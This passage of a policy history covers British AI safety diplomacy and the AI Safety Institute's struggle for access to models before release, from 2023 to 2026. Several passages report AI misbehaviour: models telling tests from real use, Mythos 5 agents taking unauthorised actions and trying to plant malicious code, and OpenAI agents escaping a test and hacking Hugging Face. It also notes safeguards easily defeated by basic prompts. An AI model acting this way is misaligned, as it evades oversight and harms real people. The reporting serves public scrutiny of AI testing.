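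Donelan told MPs that she did not dismiss these concerns, but that there could be no "substantive conversation about AI" without the leading AI nations, and that China was second in the world. She pointed out that sceptics had wrongly predicted that China would not attend, then that it would not sign, and then that it would not agree to keep working with the others.

She was right about the first two, but the third is harder to judge. China signed the Declaration and, along with every other country present, welcomed the plan for a scientific report. However, neither China nor any Chinese company is listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the 2 November statement about examining new models. At the next summit, in Seoul, China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join their statement. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed the companies' commitments there.

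China's limited participation partly addresses the security objection, because China joined the general discussion but stayed out of the more sensitive agreement on testing. It also limits what Donelan could claim for the invitation, since she had won China's agreement that the risks were real but no agreement on how anyone would examine Chinese models.

### Who was left out, and her answers

Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, asked why the organisers had excluded the creative industries, for whom AI was an "existential" matter. He said they had been offered a separate discussion later, which the technology platforms would not attend. Donelan replied that a two-day meeting about frontier AI could not include everybody, that she and a junior minister had attended discussions with the creative sector beforehand, and that the government was working on a copyright code of practice. The code, on which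 her answer relied heavily, soon failed.

Scottish National Party MPs complained that the government had kept the devolved administrations out. Donelan said she had met her Scottish and Welsh counterparts days before, that AI was not a devolved matter, and that the UK government had represented the people of Scotland. Her constitutional point was correct for AI policy, but she often named hospitals and schools as the places where AI would do most good, and the devolved governments run both in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

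Civil society groups had a broader complaint. In Theos' *Letter AI Faith and Civil Society Commission*, faith and community leaders asked Donelan to let all parts of society contribute to the rules. Von Thun and a co-author argued in *Rishi Sunak’s AI plan has no teeth* that the organisers had favoured large companies over campaigners, and so had nothing useful to say about the power of those companies. They wanted tough competition enforcement. Donelan later replied to the Lords committee about civil society's share of the places, but she did not address competition. The Declaration does not mention it either, although participants did discuss market concentration.

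Other critics thought she was focusing on the wrong dangers. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told peers that Britain was "tunnelling in on safety and risk" and called those risks hypothetical compared with the more immediate effects on society, according to Computer Weekly's *Michelle Donelan reaffirms UK's commitment to AI safety*. In the Commons, Greg Clark welcomed the summit but asked for action on AI already in use. Donelan's department replied in its written statement that work on frontier risks did not rule out work on existing ones. She had already made harms to society one of the four opening themes.

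That agenda was wider than the one the organisers had first described, perhaps partly because of the critics. Still, the results stayed close to the original plan. The new testing and the scientific report focused on frontier models, while regulators remained responsible for everyday harms and had little extra money to deal with them.

### The Bengio report

Donelan's department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead a "State of the Science" report. Bengio already advised the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce and had commented on a draft of the October risk paper. Academics would write the report with advice from a panel nominated by the participating countries. The report was meant to give governments a common account of the evidence, including where experts disagreed, while leaving policy decisions to the governments.

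Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. Thirty countries, including China, nominated its advisers, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The experts sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. They were about as divided on loss of control as the British officials had been in 2023. Some thought it implausible and others thought it likely, but they broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause it.

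In the second edition, published in February 2026, the experts reported that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring. Several developers had also released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2023 the British officials had been unsure whether a model gave any more help than a web search.

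This report has probably lasted better than anything else agreed at Bletchley. It continued after changes of government in London and Washington, and it did not need any company's permission to do so.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Donelan prepared for it with an industry event at techUK on 14 May, according to techUK's *AI Safety*. Sunak and the Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, led an online session for national leaders on the first day. Donelan and Lee Jong-ho, the Korean science minister, co-chaired the ministers' meeting in Seoul on the second. Sunak called the general election that day.

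The UK government announced on the opening day that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all seven that had answered Donelan's request the year before, along with xAI, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu. The signatories publicly committed to responsible capability scaling, which had previously been one practice on a list of options. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, and to set out the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

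Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make chemical or biological weapons or escaping human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. That summit produced no common thresholds, and Britain, by then under Labour, refused to sign its closing statement.

The companies did rather better at first. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had not published scaling policies at the time of Bletchley, but all three had done so by the Paris summit. Many of the sixteen also sent their first safety reports to the OECD, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Reporting on each new model proved harder. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini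 2.5 Pro. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) noted that Meta had released only a brief document on Llama 4, and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Bletchley definition of frontier AI allows that argument because it is tied to the most advanced models of the time.

By July 2026 companies were retreating from their safety pledges even as their models improved, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, had asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine developers. They gave the industry its lowest marks for existential safety, which includes keeping a very capable system under human control. Two of the Seoul signatories, xAI and Mistral,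 did not answer the institute's questions.

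## What was the AI Safety Institute for, and did companies let it test their models?

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) let the British government examine advanced models itself instead of relying only on what developers published. But the institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. From 2024 several leading companies did agree, and over the next two years some gave it deeper access. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly launched a model without letting the institute test it first.

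### From national capability to safety

When Sunak and Donelan launched the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, its purpose was mainly economic. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they promised to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on AI for public services, so that Britain would have "sovereign" capabilities. They expected the first public service pilots within six months. They modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and it reported directly to both of them. The plan included safety largely because people would not adopt systems they distrusted. Donelan emphasised safety more than the rest of the announcement did, calling safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop".

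The emphasis had changed by 18 June, when Ian Hogarth became chair during Donelan's leave. His main task for the coming months was safety research ahead of the summit, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He agreed to sell his stakes in companies building foundation models. In July he and one of Donelan's advisers were recruiting researchers, and by September the team had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce.

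On 2 November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. Policy teams in DSIT kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and building up British capabilities, which had dominated the April announcement.

Donelan told MPs a week later that the government had confirmed the institute's funding for the rest of the decade. But in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which she presented to Parliament, ministers promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 budget each year only if the institute could show that it still needed the money.

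### Testing without certifying

In her foreword to that paper, Donelan wrote that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were testing advanced systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public.

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs on 8 November 2023 that the case for state testing was that companies could not do all of it well (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Private firms lacked the secret knowledge of weapons and cyber threats needed to test for the worst dangers. They were also under growing pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but it had no serious competitor then.

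AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes four methods the institute planned to use. Staff would put large sets of questions to a model automatically, to get a rough picture of what it knew. Experts would then try to draw out dangerous abilities and break its safeguards. In "human uplift" studies, researchers would compare what people could do with the model to what they could do with existing tools such as a web search. Finally, staff would test models as agents, which can make plans and use software with little supervision.

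Early results showed that the accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Testers got past one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts. In a test of bias, researchers told a model about a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time if they were not.

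The institute would not certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for a decision to release one, and its staff described their work as a "secondary check". There was good scientific reason for this, since the field had almost no agreed standards and failing to find a dangerous ability in a model does not show that the model lacks it. Government certification might also have let developers shift the blame if something went wrong.

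The institute was not a regulator, so a developer could receive a worrying result and release the model anyway. The government hoped companies would act on the risks the institute identified. Greg Clark asked whether the institute would at least issue technical guidance to regulators, as the US planned for its own institute. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official in charge of digital technology, said it was too early to be definite. He thought the institute might pass on findings about, for example, AI's effect on financial stability.

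### What the companies had agreed

The institute inherited a promise by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to give access to their models. Time reported that Sunak had persuaded the heads of these companies to let officials test the models before release. In public, the companies' commitment in June 2023 was vaguer. They would give "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes, which might not mean access before release.

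The better-known agreement came on the second day of the Bletchley summit, at a session that Sunak chaired. Ten countries, the EU and nine companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one) took part. According to the UK government's statement on the session, they "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They agreed that new models needed rigorous assessment before and after release, that developers had a responsibility to design and carry out safety tests, and that governments had a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken".

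The companies did not promise to give AISI any particular model, or say how long it would have or how thoroughly it could examine one. The governments described their role as covering models "developed within their countries". Read literally, this left the US government to make sure someone tested the models of most leading developers, which were American, while Britain could hope to receive the results. The governments added that every country kept its responsibility to protect its own citizens, but that gave Britain no right to see a model.

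Donelan described this in much stronger terms in the Commons on 9 November. Hansard records her saying that the summit had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models". Testing before release was a shared aim, but "Government-led" had little basis in the text. She also said that the agreement mattered because new models were only six months away. She did not explicitly promise that the institute would test those models first, but MPs could reasonably have understood her that way.

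The day before, Clifford had also described the agreement in stronger terms than the published text, telling the committee that all nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing before they released their next models. But he was franker about its limits, saying that it was non-binding and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". A company that ignored the agreement therefore risked only bad publicity.

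He also said the institute wanted to use each model in the form the public would get, without the company recording the institute's questions. It was not asking for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would allow someone to copy it. Officials would need the whole model only if the developer planned to release it openly. They were still negotiating these terms with the first three companies, because the contracts raised difficult questions about trade secrets and security.

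Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". The company leaders quoted in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* praised the institute and looked forward to working with it, but none mentioned handing over a model.

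### The dispute over access in 2024

In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that his team had begun testing leading companies' models before release. He had 23 technical researchers by then and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In the March Budget, Jeremy Hunt confirmed that the institute had tested one frontier model before the model was launched. Neither man named a model or a company.

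In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had given the institute access to its models before release. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 in March without the institute testing it first, and OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Others at the companies worried about leaks of intellectual property and delayed launches.

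Governments at Bletchley had spoken of models developed in their own countries, so Clegg's argument fits the text quite well, even though it sounded like an evasion. Clark's point about practical difficulty also matches what Clifford had told MPs about the contracts. The companies had a weaker excuse for not publicly correcting Sunak and Donelan during the five months they described the agreement as firm.

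The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, at first saw the story as strong evidence that companies would drop safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. Some newsletter readers replied that they could find no such commitment. The Center then accepted that the companies had broken no specific written promise, but thought they had probably made an informal one and violated its spirit. It pointed out that the companies had not disputed the agreement when Politico asked about it.

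Others questioned whether Politico was right. One participant in an online discussion had heard from people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models. They supposedly could not say more because of secrecy about unreleased models. This claim is second-hand and anonymous, although Hogarth had also written of "companies" in the plural. However, Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, understood that by late June the institute had received models only from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Politico may have missed one or two tests, but access was clearly patchy in the six months Donelan had talked about.

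AISI tested several publicly available language models in April and found that even basic tricks could defeat their safeguards. Some people wrongly doubted that it was testing language models at all, as an article republished by OpenUK (2024) claimed in May. The companies had already released the models AISI tested, so the results did not settle the argument about access.

That month, the Commons committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, name any company that had refused testing, and say whether developers had made changes as a result of the tests. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported the committee's concern that a lack of access would undermine the institute's purpose. Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether it had tested all the models it had been promised, but got no response. Sunak had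 already called the election, which left Donelan's department little chance to reply to the committee.

Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching it in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. An online post about the launch, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the access was probably shallow. Anthropic had described its techniques for getting past a model's refusals as internal, which suggested that the British testers did not have them. If so, they might have missed dangerous abilities that determined users would find later. The post inferred this from what Anthropic left out, so the suspicion is reasonable but unconfirmed.

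### Partners in Washington, San Francisco and Ottawa

Donelan signed the agreement with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, on 1 April 2024. The two countries' institutes would develop tests together, explore exchanging staff, and carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. The agreement gave neither institute a right to see unreleased models. It did give Britain a partner in the country where most of the developers were, and it partly addressed Clegg's complaint about duplicate tests.

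TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported that in August the two companies made their own deals with the American institute, which planned to work with AISI on its feedback to them. By then Clark was calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". That October the two institutes tested an unreleased model together for the first time, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, noted that the testers had access for only a limited period but gave Anthropic their findings before the launch. According to AISI, the institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1. These tests, done after Donelan had left office, came much closer to what she had described to MPs than anything that happened while she was a minister.

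On 20 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, Donelan announced that the institute would open an office in San Francisco that summer. The office would be close to the main American companies and to much of the expertise in testing these models. The institute had to compete with those companies for engineers.

She announced a partnership with Canada the same day. The two countries would share expertise on testing, make it easier for staff to move between them, and jointly research AI's wider effects on society. Canada had not yet opened an institute and no leading developer was based there, so the agreement helped with research more than with getting access to companies' models.

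### A new name and deeper access

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The OECD describes this as a broader mandate, with more work on cyber attacks and hostile uses of AI, but the institute would no longer focus on bias, the subject of its career advice experiment. Testing frontier models remained its main job, including after DSIT closed in July 2026 and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office.

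The institute's access had improved a great deal by then. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had worked with its systems at several stages of development, including versions never released to the public. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that they had also received internal security information. Anthropic changed its safeguards because of the researchers' attempts to break them. This was the strongest evidence that a voluntary arrangement could work, since the testers got well beyond the shallow access of 2024 and the developer acted on what they found.

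In 2026 the institute tested much more capable models. In April it reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In July, during a cyber test with real internet access, agents running on Mythos 5 and another model took 19 unauthorised actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, but a person rejected the code.

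Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the episode for the institute. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in the other developers' models they tested. Public institutions can learn such things only if they have the models and enough skilled staff to study them.

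### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given AISI access before the release, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time that the institute had been left out of testing before an Anthropic release, but it had also been left out before the release of Claude 3 in 2024. Mythos 5.1 was the first reported exception after access had become routine.

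Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. At launch, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which can do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Anthropic says people could misuse. As Ticong pointed out, these restrictions cannot be the whole reason, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in a similar way and AISI had still tested it.

British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a related fear that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. Both fears had some basis. In June the US had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just begun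 testing that model after months of talks, and it did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more decisions like it. In his view, the US government now treats America's lead in AI as a security asset and may see early access by foreign institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about safety. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart, so testing in the US would not fully make up for the loss. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

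The Cabinet Office played the matter down, saying that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the week before. Mythos 5.1 could therefore have been an exception, and TNW suggested that the next launch would show whether it was. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from either company, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. If the report is right, the problem goes beyond one company or one unusually sensitive model. Matt Rodda had asked Donelan about this situation in 2023.

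In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who now chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September, before the news about Mythos 5.1. Her letter, published as the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. She also objected to Clifford joining Anthropic in a global lobbying role while continuing to chair a public research agency.

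Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September. When Burnham spoke on 30 November, testing by the institute was still voluntary.
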